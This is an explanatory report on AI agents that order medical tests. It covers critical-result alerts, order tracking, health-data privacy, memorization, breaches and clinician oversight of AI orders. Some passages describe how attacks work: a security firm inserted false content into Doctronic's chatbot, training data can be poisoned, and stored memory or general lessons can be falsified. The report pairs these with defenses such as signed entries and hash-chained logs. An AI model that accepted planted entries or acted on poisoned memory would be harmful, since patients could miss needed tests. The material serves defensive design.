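### Critical results, nights and weekends

A critical result is one so abnormal that someone must act on it at once. *The communication of critical and unexpected pathology results* (Croal and Godber, 2026) suggests limits for UK laboratories, which each laboratory then adapts with local clinicians. Under the suggested limits, an adult's potassium result is critical if it is 2.5 mmol/L or below, or 6.5 mmol/L or above. The laboratory first rules out a spoiled sample, then contacts the clinical team within two hours, usually by telephone.

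Mrs. Dunn's 5.6 would not prompt a call under these limits. Even 6.6 might not, because the guidance invites laboratories to agree on higher limits for patients with known kidney disease. Lower limits would catch more people but also produce more calls. *Assessment of a laboratory critical risk result notification protocol* describes a Spanish hospital that kept its limit at 6.5 instead of 6.0, partly to avoid the extra calls. An AI service therefore has to read every result, because it can't rely on the laboratory to call about all the ones that matter.

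In the United States, when a result indicates an imminent threat to life, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the laboratory to immediately alert whoever requested the test and, if there is one, the person responsible for using the result. The eCFR, the code's online edition, requires the order form to ask for a contact person for such results where applicable. If the service gives only its company name and a general inbox, the laboratory may send the alert promptly without reaching anyone who can help.

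Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, a US body, must also have written procedures on who reports critical results, to whom and how fast. This requirement is in the commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026. An earlier version (2024) named the intended recipient as the "responsible licensed caregiver", a term that does not cover AI agents.

Critical results are hardest to deliver when the clinic is closed, which for a practice open 50 hours a week is 70 percent of the time. In a 2010 survey of 74 English laboratories, cited in an older Royal College of Pathologists guideline, more than 40 percent had found it difficult to pass potentially critical results to out-of-hours services. One cause, according to Medical Forum's *Critical laboratory results after dark*, is that the laboratory often lacks the clinician's personal after-hours number. In a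 Nigerian survey, *Critical values notification*, 51 of 69 laboratories had no procedure for when the caregiver could not be reached.

A service that orders tests at any hour needs a clinician on call whenever a laboratory might report. That clinician needs Mrs. Dunn's record, her address, her telephone number, a second number in case the first goes unanswered, and the authority to send her to an emergency department. The Spanish hospital added the emergency medical service as a fallback, and failed notifications fell considerably, especially for outpatients.

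Software could also call the patient. *Analysis of Laboratory Repeat Critical Values at a Large Tertiary Teaching Hospital* describes a Chinese hospital where, in 2010, laboratory staff called outpatients or their families first, then the ordering physician, then the emergency center. Croal and Godber recommend instead that the laboratory tell only the requesting team, and that the team know before the result appears in the patient's app. Calling Mrs. Dunn directly would save time, but she would need treatment that the software can't give. The software could reasonably call both her and the clinician, as long as it keeps calling until a clinician confirms having taken over.

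### What checking between visits can add

Software that rereads every record each night could catch many of these failures, and its checks would continue when clinicians go on leave or finish a rotation. In 13 of Powell and colleagues' cases, patients came to the clinic while an earlier abnormal result went unreviewed. A program that searched the record before each appointment could have shown the clinician that result.

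Simpler software has produced measurable gains. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* compared an emergency department before and after it made electronic sign-off of radiology reports mandatory. Clinicians acknowledged 396 of 553 abnormal results (71.6 percent) before the change and all 702 afterward, but a clinician can acknowledge a report without acting on it. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* summarizes reviews in which email notices made clinicians more aware of pending and final results, but awareness doesn't guarantee treatment either. In five of the VA cases, the diagnosis came late even though staff had a computer-generated list of high-risk results to follow up.

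Little evidence about AI agents exists beyond companies' own accounts. Of the 29 agents in the evidence map by Xu and colleagues, 20 had no peer-reviewed evaluation, and none had a prospective study of its effect on clinical work. The map includes a product that makes automatic follow-up calls, but the only evidence for it comes from its vendor and the press. The map lists flagging duplicate orders as an opportunity, not a demonstrated ability. The Amazon executive's story about his assistant and the forgotten blood tests is only an anecdote. A fairly inexpensive trial could settle whether the assistant helps by comparing how many overdue tests patients complete with and without it.

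The trial should also count the alerts the system sends. *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* reports that VA clinicians in its focus groups already received many alerts they considered unnecessary. Powell and colleagues describe a covering clinician who got more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal result among them. An assistant that finds one forgotten test but sends 20 needless messages could make that clinician's workload worse.

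### Keeping every order open until someone acts

Before an order goes out, one named clinician needs to be made responsible for the result, regardless of who may legally order the test. In one VA case, a primary care physician and a specialist both received a patient's biopsy results, and neither took appropriate action. Under Australian pathology guidelines quoted by the medical insurer MDA National (2019), the requester remains responsible until someone has taken appropriate clinical action, and should have a suitable delegate whenever absent. An AI service's software should block an order if the named clinician has left or has no cover.

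The other controls depend on tracking each order through fixed stages. Ngo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, describe agent designs that set out the permitted stages of a task and the moves between them, which makes the system's behavior more consistent. Theirs is a conceptual review, with no trial of such a design. Applied to Mrs. Dunn's order of March 23, it might look like this, with time limits that are mostly illustrations:

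| The order stays open until | Time limit | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory confirms that it has the order | Same day | Staff trace the order before anyone sends another |
| Mrs. Dunn gives blood | March 30 | She gets a reminder, then a call |
| The laboratory reports | One day after the draw | Staff call the laboratory |
| The named clinician reads the result | One working day; at once if critical | The delegate receives it |
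| The clinician records a decision and Mrs. Dunn hears of it | Seven days at most; sooner for high potassium | A clinic manager steps in |

Ordinary software, not the language model, should run the timer for each ordered test, so that a result misfiled in the memory can't stop it. The timer should stop only when a laboratory result arrives with the matching order number and patient identifier. Otherwise it will keep running and eventually raise the alarm.

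The system needs to limit how many alarms it sends to clinicians. If patients complete about 78 percent of the tests ordered while they are at home, a clinic that orders 200 such tests a month will never get results for about 43 of them. Most of those patients probably need a reminder or help with transport, which the software or a clerk can provide. The clinician should be alerted about patients who still don't come, and about anyone like Mrs. Dunn, for whom another week's delay could be dangerous.

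## Who can read, change or lose the stored record?

Mrs. Dunn's clinic, the AI company, and the companies that supply its servers and language model may all hold parts of what she has told the assistant. She can usually read and delete what the app shows her, but she has less control over the other copies. In the United States, legal protection depends on who holds the data. The data can be stolen, and a false entry that stays in the memory can change which tests the system orders months later.

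### Where the copies are

When Mrs. Dunn mentions the ibuprofen, her message and the entries from her stored record pass through the AI company's software, a cloud host's servers and a language model that a different company may run. Each company may also keep logs of its software's activity, which help staff trace faults and misuse and may contain her message. If the assistant sends a summary to her physician, the EHR may then mention the ibuprofen too.

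| Copy | What Mrs. Dunn can usually do |
|---|---|
| The clinic's EHR | Read most of it and request corrections, which the clinic may refuse; rarely delete anything |
| The AI company's memory and conversations | Read, correct and delete them in the app |
| Copies at the cloud host and model provider | Nothing directly; she relies on the AI company to have its suppliers delete them |
| Logs and backups | Rarely see them; they may outlast a deletion |

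OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) allows a limited number of authorized staff and service providers to access health data to improve model safety, unless the user has opted out. Doctronic's *Privacy Policy* lets the company's clinical and quality staff review conversations, and lists outside vendors that store data, run AI models and label data. Under Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, patients also agree to receive health information by email and text message, although these messages create further copies and others could intercept them. The company excludes a few subjects from these messages, such as HIV status and genetic test results.

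A correction may not replace the old version everywhere. According to Stanford Health Care's *MyHealth Privacy Policy*, the hospital may keep the unrevised copy after a patient changes or deletes something in its app. This makes medical sense because anyone investigating a mistake later needs to see what the physician saw at the time. But the old version needs an end date, or the AI may reintroduce the error.

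### When US health privacy law applies

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), binds health insurers, most providers, and the "business associates" that handle patient data for them, such as a clinic's software supplier. Business associates must sign a contract to protect the data. Whether HIPAA applies therefore depends on who runs a service and for whom, so a company can hold sensitive health data without being covered.

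If Mrs. Dunn's clinic supplies the assistant, HIPAA covers what she tells it about the ibuprofen. If she instead uses a consumer app she chose herself, HIPAA usually doesn't apply, even when the app holds a copy of her clinic's record. OpenAI offers no business associate agreement for Health in ChatGPT and directs hospitals to separate products. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* describes its assistant as a type of wellness product that HIPAA mostly doesn't cover. The privacy group EPIC points out in *A Health Privacy Check-Up* that many people assume HIPAA does cover such apps.

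HIPAA can cover only part of a service. Doctronic's affiliated physicians come under HIPAA when they bill insurers, while the company's own privacy policy covers its AI platform. A patient who describes the same symptom to the chatbot and then to the physician may not notice that different rules apply.

HIPAA gives patients a right to see their records and request corrections, but no general right to have them deleted. It also lets companies use data once they have properly removed patients' identities. According to The Next Web (2026), Amazon trains its health assistant on "abstracted patterns" from many patients' conversations and considers this permissible under HIPAA. Microsoft keeps audio and transcripts from Dragon Copilot, its assistant for clinicians, for up to 90 days and uses data without direct identifiers to improve its models.

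### The Federal Trade Commission and European law

The main federal regulator of health data outside HIPAA is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as promising not to share health data and then sharing it. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule also requires many health apps to tell users and the commission about breaches, including unauthorized disclosures by the company itself. In 2023, the drug-discount company GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with advertising companies without their permission. Citizen Health, a company that collects patients' data, says it is not covered by HIPAA but is subject to the FTC's rules and a California medical privacy law.

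The FTC mostly acts after something has gone wrong, and its rules don't give every patient a right to see or erase the data. Some states fill part of this gap. OpenAI and Doctronic both cite consumer health data laws in Washington and Nevada. Depending on where patients live, Doctronic (2026) lets them see, correct or delete such data and withdraw consent to its collection.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects health data whether a hospital or an app company holds them. It bans their use unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or care by professionals bound to secrecy. People can ask for access, correction and erasure, but a provider may refuse to erase records that the law requires it to keep. Companies must report most breaches to the regulator within 72 hours. The GDPR also restricts decisions made entirely by software if they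 significantly affect a person. Ordering a routine blood test might not have such an effect, but withholding one from a sick patient could. An earlier OpenAI help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK from the service, which is now open only to US users.

### What three services promise

The table compares Microsoft's terms as of June 2026 with OpenAI's and Doctronic's as of November.

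| | Health in ChatGPT | Copilot Health | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from other providers | Copies them; deletes them within 30 days after the user disconnects the source | Reads them when needed and does not store them | Gathers them from health networks |
| Conversations | Stay until the user deletes them | Stay for 18 months by default | Stay as long as "reasonably necessary" |
| Training AI models | No training of the main models on connected data or on chats that use them | No training on health data | May train on de-identified chats, but not on data from Utah renewals |
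| Deletion | User can delete chats and memories | User can delete all health data in the settings | On request, but clinical records stay for at least the legal minimum |

Microsoft's approach to connected records is the safest of the three in one respect: the company stores no copy that a thief could take or the AI could confuse with a newer version. But facts that only the patient has reported still have to be stored in a conversation or profile. If Mrs. Dunn mentioned the ibuprofen only in a chat, the 18-month limit could delete that message while she still takes the drug. With OpenAI's ChatGPT, disconnecting the clinic doesn't remove a laboratory result that the AI has already repeated in a conversation.

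OpenAI has also changed how ChatGPT separates health data from other data. Its June 2026 notice described a dedicated memory for ChatGPT Health that the main ChatGPT account could not read. By November, the project that holds users' older health chats still had this separation, but new health conversations could create memories that ChatGPT uses elsewhere. ChatGPT may also use connected data to find a restaurant that suits a person's allergy. Users who want to keep health memories apart have to set up a separate project or turn memory off.

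Companies can promise more in their simpler statements than in their legal terms. Doctronic's *Your Health Data is Safe and Secure* says that deleted data disappear from all systems within 30 days. Under its terms, the company keeps clinical records for longer and disclaims responsibility for any failure to delete a user's content. In June 2026, a copy of the terms on another part of Doctronic's site said that the company did not train its AI on users' conversations, but its November policy allows training on de-identified ones. OpenAI's help page says that the company does not train on connected health data, whatever the user's settings, but its privacy notice makes that commitment only "by default".

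A service that orders tests cannot let patients delete everything. Amazon lets patients ask it to delete their health data, but the law requires it to keep items such as visit notes and prescription records. A service that orders tests needs to keep records of those orders too, because someone may have to find out years later why the system requested a test or failed to. Before Mrs. Dunn deletes the conversation about ibuprofen, the software should warn her that this conversation is also the reason for her early blood test.

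### Can a model reveal the records it learned from?

A model can memorize parts of its training data, which creates another kind of copy. Deleting Mrs. Dunn's entry from a database would not remove what a model had already learned from that entry.

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested this on EHRMamba2, a model trained on the hospital records in MIMIC-IV. EHRMamba2 predicts the next codes in a patient's sequence of diagnoses, drugs and tests, and doesn't hold conversations.

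The team imagined an attacker who knows part of a patient's record and wants to discover a sensitive diagnosis. They gave the model either the patient's age alone or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the record, after removing any directly related to the diagnosis. The model then generated many possible continuations, and the team counted a diagnosis as predicted if it appeared in more than 30 percent of them. The table shows the percentage of patients with each kind of diagnosis for whom the model predicted it.

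| What the attacker knows | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 codes | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 20 codes | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 50 codes | 1.8 | 8.4 | 11.4 |

With 50 codes, the model's positive predictions were right 41 percent of the time for infectious diseases, 58 percent for substance abuse and 72 percent for mental health. Only about 5 to 7 percent of patients had each kind of diagnosis, so random guesses would have been right far less often.

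However, a correct prediction may come from medical knowledge. In one case, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a physician might. The team was more concerned about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 percent of continuations. This prediction may also come from medical knowledge, since heavy drinkers often fall.

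Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age and ran the prediction again to test whether the model had memorized that patient or learned general patterns. A model that has memorized one person should stop predicting the diagnosis when that person's details change slightly. In the two examples they describe most fully, the predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests the model had learned general patterns. In two other attacks, a second program could not recover sensitive diagnoses from the vectors that the model uses to represent patients, and the model's confidence did not reliably show whether a person's record had been in the training data.

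People with rare conditions face more risk because a single unusual code can identify them. The team found two rare codes that led the model to predict a sensitive diagnosis. However, both codes, one for dependence on sedatives and one for a mild manic episode, were already strongly associated with that diagnosis. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, argues in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that there is little risk if an attacker must already know a dozen of a patient's laboratory results. This is reasonable if the attacker is a stranger, but an employer, a relative or an insurer may know that much.

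These results apply to one model that works with codes. Models that learn from free text need separate tests, such as those in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), which fine-tuned language models on the records of 13,000 Yale inpatients. A persistent memory avoids the problem if the company stores it outside the model and never trains a model on it.

### A breach that disrupted care

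Attackers can also steal the database itself. US government records list 747 breaches over 24 months that each affected more than 500 people, according to MIT News. Most involved hacking or other computer incidents.

The largest known US breach shows how such attacks can affect care as well as privacy. In February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter the systems of Change Healthcare, a company that passes claims and prescription information between providers, pharmacies and insurers. The entry point lacked multifactor authentication, a second check such as a code sent to a phone. The attackers copied data and then encrypted systems so that the company couldn't use them. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, eventually estimated that the breach had affected about 190 million people.

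Change Healthcare disconnected its systems to contain the attack, and for weeks many pharmacies struggled to check patients' insurance. The American Hospital Association surveyed almost 1,000 hospitals that March, and 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care, including delays in authorizing necessary treatment. The association represents the hospitals that lost money, and the survey didn't measure harm to individual patients. Change Healthcare was not an AI service, but an AI company that stores patient records for thousands of clinics would be a similar single point of failure.

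### Why false entries matter more when memory persists

An intruder who reads Mrs. Dunn's record violates her privacy, and one who changes it can affect her treatment. If an intruder adds a normal potassium result dated March 28, the system could cancel the test due on March 30, as it could because of her husband's misfiled result. The false result stays in the system's memory after the session ends, whereas a chatbot without memory would lose it. An intruder can also choose an entry that fits the rest of the record, which makes it harder to notice than an accidental error.

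In 2026, the security firm Mindgard reported that users could insert false content into the answers and medical summaries of Doctronic's public chatbot, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. Doctronic replied that a physician reviews prescriptions nationwide and that strict rules limit what the Utah program can renew. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle says that the Utah system differs from the one Mindgard tested, reads patients' drugs from their medical records, and cannot change a dose. Utah's Office of AI Policy told MedCity News that it knew of such risks before the pilot began and had required safeguards, incident reports and physician review.

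These replies are fairly convincing for a service that can only renew listed drugs, but they would be less so for an assistant that has a long memory and can order many kinds of tests. Pavelle also stresses that Mindgard's false content appeared in a single session and changed nothing for other users, but a system that saved the content to memory would carry it into later sessions. Mindgard sells security testing, so it has an interest in publicizing such weaknesses, and it did not show that any patient was harmed.

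Tampering can also affect the model itself. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that as few as 100 to 500 false training samples can compromise a medical AI model, however large the rest of the training set is. They estimate, from hypothetical scenarios rather than real incidents, that hospitals would commonly need 6 to 12 months to notice. A single false entry could corrupt one patient's stored record, though it would normally affect only that patient.

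Agents that also store general lessons about how to do their work need extra protection. A false lesson such as "this clinic doesn't repeat potassium after dose changes" could lead the system to skip the test for every patient.

### Keeping intruders and false entries out

Developers can begin by giving each patient a separate store with its own access key, so that a stolen key exposes only one patient's record. General lessons that apply across patients should be kept in another store, which patients' conversations can't change.

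The software should also have only the access it needs for the current task. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, guidance on a general office assistant, explains that the assistant can use only information the employee already has permission to see. NHS England advises that agents built with it should not access patient record systems. An agent that orders tests needs such access, but the access can be limited to one patient's record at a time and can end when the task is finished.

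Signed entries make later changes detectable. When the software stores an entry, it uses a secret key *k* to compute a short code:

code = F(*k*, patient, date, source, text)

F is a standard cryptographic function, and nobody can feasibly produce the right code without the key. If an intruder changes "4.9" to "3.9", the code no longer matches and the software rejects the entry. Including the patient's identifier also prevents someone from copying a valid entry into another person's record. But a valid code only shows that an approved program stored this text and that nobody has changed it since. If Mrs. Dunn gives the wrong dose, or an intruder logs in as her, the false entry will still have a valid code.

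Audit logs record who read or changed each entry. To make the log itself hard to alter, the software can link every line to the one before it:

*hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁*, *eₙ*)

Here *eₙ* is the newest event, and H turns its input into a short fingerprint. Changing an old event would alter every later fingerprint, which the clinic could detect if it kept a recent fingerprint on a separate system. Someone still has to read the log. The log should refer to entries in the patient's record by number where possible, so that it doesn't become another copy of the patient's history.

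Even with these controls, some false entries will get through, so permission to write to the memory should be separate from permission to place orders. The program that talks with Mrs. Dunn could store her statements and propose a test, while a second program with its own login checks the proposal against the EHR and the clinic's rules before placing the order. The second program should also run the fixed schedule for essential monitoring, which a false entry can't cancel. Doctronic's terms describe a related check for its Utah service, which may pass a case to a physician when it finds a newer or conflicting prescription record. The separation matters more as products combine patient records with test ordering. Lotus AI, for example, advertises an app that connects health records and offers laboratory orders, with licensed physicians providing the care.

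These are established security methods, but there is little direct evidence of how well they protect medical AI agents. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing several models' answers and having clinicians investigate disagreements, but they describe this defense as unvalidated. It would do little against a false memory entry that all the models read.

### When the store is unavailable

A service that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Doctronic offers its free AI tool "as available" and accepts no responsibility if the tool fails to store a user's content. A company may also close an account or go out of business. If that happened, Mrs. Dunn's clinic would still have its EHR, but it could lose the ibuprofen entry and the tasks that exist only in the assistant's memory.

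The most dangerous failure is one nobody notices. If the store is down on March 23, the nightly program may receive an empty list and treat it as meaning that Mrs. Dunn has no tests due. The software has to distinguish an empty record from a failed lookup. If the lookup fails, it should stop ordering tests and alert the clinic. It should not let the language model continue without the stored record, because the model may give a confident answer based on an incomplete history.

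Clinics need a way to work during an outage. They can use the EHR to store open orders, due dates and facts that patients have reported, and keep a recent read-only copy on a separate system in case the EHR fails too. Staff can then telephone the patients whose tests can't wait. When the service returns, it has to run every check it missed, allowing for orders that staff placed by hand during the outage.

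## Does a clinician's approval make the orders safe?

Clinicians who review an AI system's work catch some of its mistakes but miss many. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), primary care physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients missed two thirds of the drafts that contained errors. Approval also can't catch the system's failure to propose a needed test, because the physician has no order to review. No published study appears to have measured how well clinicians check test orders from an agent with persistent memory. The evidence comes instead from simulated consultations, written cases and AI summaries of charts.

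### Four ways to supervise the same order

| Arrangement | What the clinician sees | Time to decide | Errors the clinician can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval of every order | The drafted order, the reason and usually a summary | Until the test is due, if the workload allows | Wrong, duplicate or pointless tests |
| Prior approval above a risk threshold | The same, but only for orders that the software rates as risky or uncertain | More per order, because there are fewer | The same, unless the software rated the order as routine |
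| Live monitoring with power to stop | The conversation as it happens | Seconds to minutes | Missed questions and misunderstandings, as well as bad orders |
| Later review of a sample | The order, the record and often the result | Days or weeks | Faults that recur, usually too late to stop the test itself |

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes several services that already use versions of these arrangements. At K Health, a virtual care company, a chatbot interviews patients and suggests treatments, but a clinician must review the case before any prescription goes out. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India and passes the ones it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. A general practitioner must rate every reply from Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth platform Alan,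 within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over. Utah's acne pilot moves from prior approval to later review as cases accumulate.

If only orders above a risk threshold need approval, clinicians can spend their time on the orders that need it most. *From chat to act* (Madrid-García, Benavent and Merino-Barbancho, 2025) describes agents that need explicit human approval only for critical actions. But the software can rate risk only from the information it has. If Mrs. Dunn's ibuprofen is missing from its memory, the software will treat her potassium test as routine monitoring and won't prompt a physician to consider doing it sooner.

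Live monitoring gives the clinician the most information. A physician who watched Mrs. Dunn's session on March 2 would have read about the ibuprofen in her own words. In Boston, a remote physician supervised AMIE's interviews with patients by screen-sharing, according to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). But live monitoring occupies a clinician during every conversation, and on March 23 there was no conversation to watch because a nightly schedule started the system.

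Physicians have long used later review to supervise nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose written agreements may include audits of charts or prescriptions. Reviewers of an AI system should sample patients rather than orders, because a sample of orders can't include a test that the system failed to request.

### Google's test of prior approval

Google tested prior approval with a version of AMIE called g-AMIE ("guardrailed" AMIE), which takes a history but may not give the patient a diagnosis or individual advice. One agent interviews the patient by text, and another checks each reply and rewrites any that contain advice. Afterward, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later sees the full transcript, the note and the message, and can edit the note and message before either sending the message or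 requesting a follow-up consultation.

Vedadi and colleagues had actors play each of 60 patients three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing who had interviewed the patient, and independent physicians rated the outcome.

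| Measure (% of cases) | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct, according to an automatic grader | 81.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3 | 93.3 | 80.0 |

The comparison makes g-AMIE look somewhat better than it should, because the clinicians were doing an unfamiliar job without training for it. One early-career physician promised a patient blood tests before the reviewer had seen the case.

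The results for the approval step are less encouraging. The reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis in about 7 percent of g-AMIE's cases and made it worse in about 22 percent. The edits also tended to make g-AMIE's choice of tests worse, but they improved its follow-up advice. The independent raters considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of the cases. In another 43 percent, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly.

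Some of this may be an artifact. g-AMIE's drafts were already good, so edits had more room to lower the ratings than to raise them. Reviewers and raters may also have disagreed about what a good note contains. The reviewers could not question the patient from their screen, and said in interviews that they wanted to. They did consistently correct made-up statements in g-AMIE's drafts.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40 percent less physician time than a full text consultation. This is a rough estimate because the consultation times came from an earlier study. Each case consisted of a single conversation, and a physician who had to check a record of many visits would save less time. Google's later *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) compared AMIE with physicians in video visits with actors. No follow-up test of g-AMIE's approval step appears to have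 come out by the end of November 2026.

### How physicians respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes Biro and colleagues' simulation, in which 20 physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90 percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. This simulation is the closest of these experiments to a queue of orders awaiting approval, where most drafts are sound and nothing marks the bad ones.

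Training physicians to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent did. One group received the original suggestions and averaged 84.9 percent on a diagnostic score. The other group received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and averaged 73.3 percent. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 23 percentage points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none.

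Wrong advice is more persuasive when it seems to have a source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The AI answers led them to correct 110 wrong answers, but also to abandon 23 right ones.

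In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The team didn't assign supportive citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of this difference.

The finding points to a risk with provenance labels, which are otherwise a sensible safeguard. A physician who checks the two laboratory results behind the earlier false entry, "Does not tolerate lisinopril 20 mg", will find both correct and may then trust the entry more.

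The rates were much lower in two pathology experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts abandoned a correct judgment to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI advice in 32 of 5,264 assessments, or 0.6 percent.

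Both percentages count every assessment, including the many in which the AI was right. In the lung study, the AI was wrong in only 120 assessments, and the pathologist adopted its error in 12 of them, or one in ten. That is still much better than Biro's physicians did, perhaps because a pathologist looks at the same slide as the AI. Someone who approves a message or an order often sees only the draft and a summary.

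Experience also helps clinicians resist wrong suggestions, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from about 80 to 20 percent, and that of very experienced readers from about 82 to 46 percent.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The physicians' notes on these patients did not differ detectably from their notes on other patients, including in the tests ordered. The physicians were evidently not copying the chatbot wholesale, but this comparison doesn't isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

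### Warnings and overrides

Software can warn the reviewer about doubtful advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Physicians who saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the suggestions. The traffic light averaged ratings from three other language models, but a false memory entry shared by those models could still mislead them.

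Clinicians also learn to ignore warnings. Ordering software already alerts them to duplicate tests and drug interactions, and they commonly override these alerts, often because the alert doesn't fit the patient. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) says that alerts based on fixed thresholds frequently miss the clinical context and so contribute to alert fatigue. A high override rate doesn't prove that care is unsafe, since many alerts deserve to be overridden, but patients can be harmed when clinicians dismiss correct alerts along with the rest.

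Suppose a program checks 1,000 AI orders, of which 30 are wrong, and flags 90 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. It raises 27 true alarms and about 49 false ones. A physician who finds that almost two alarms in three are false will be tempted to dismiss them without checking, and will then miss some of the 27 wrong orders the program flagged.

### What the summary leaves out

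Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false statements, because there is no statement to check against the record. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports comments from 10 physicians on 147 AI summaries of patients' charts. The physicians reported missing information 46 times and wrong or invented information 5 times. One summary didn't mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it covered did. The tool ran on a model from 2023 that could read only a few notes at once, so newer tools may omit less. But the 46 reports include only the omissions that a physician noticed.

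Human review can work very well when the reviewer already knows what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinics, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Clinicians who check a note of their own visit remember what the patient said. The physician who approves Mrs. Dunn's order can't check it against memory in this way, because he or she took no part in the conversation about her knee.

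In the earlier example, the memory wrongly lists Mrs. Dunn's ibuprofen as stopped. The approval screen would show the routine tests due on March 30, the higher lisinopril dose and no interacting drugs. The order would look reasonable, and the physician would probably approve it. Only in the transcript, where Mrs. Dunn said she had stopped "for a few days", would the physician find a reason to test sooner.

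Approval therefore requires access to the source record. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that summaries name their source documents and dates, separate documented facts from the model's interpretation, and let clinicians verify high-risk items. g-AMIE's screen met part of this standard by showing the transcript beside the note. In one case, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer could have found the omission by reading the transcript.

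Reading the whole record isn't practical for a patient with years of visits. Kahl and colleagues cite an analysis in which clinicians spent more than five minutes reviewing each patient's chart. At five minutes per order, reviewing 1,000 orders would take 83 hours. A better screen would show a few items that ordinary software copies from the records, such as the current medication list, the latest relevant results, and the patient's own recent statements about drugs. The language model shouldn't choose these items, because it could leave out the same fact twice.

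### How many wrong orders get through?

The numbers in this calculation are illustrations, not measurements. Let *N* be the number of orders, *e* the share that are wrong, and *c* the share of wrong orders that the reviewer catches. The number of wrong orders that get through is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

If 3 percent of 1,000 orders are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60 percent of the errors stops 18 and lets 12 through.

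| Orders | Share of errors caught | Wrong orders | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 40% (tired reviewer) | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 33% (as in Biro's simulation) | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 60% | 90 | 54 | 36 |
| 3,000 | 40% (tired reviewer) | 90 | 36 | 54 |

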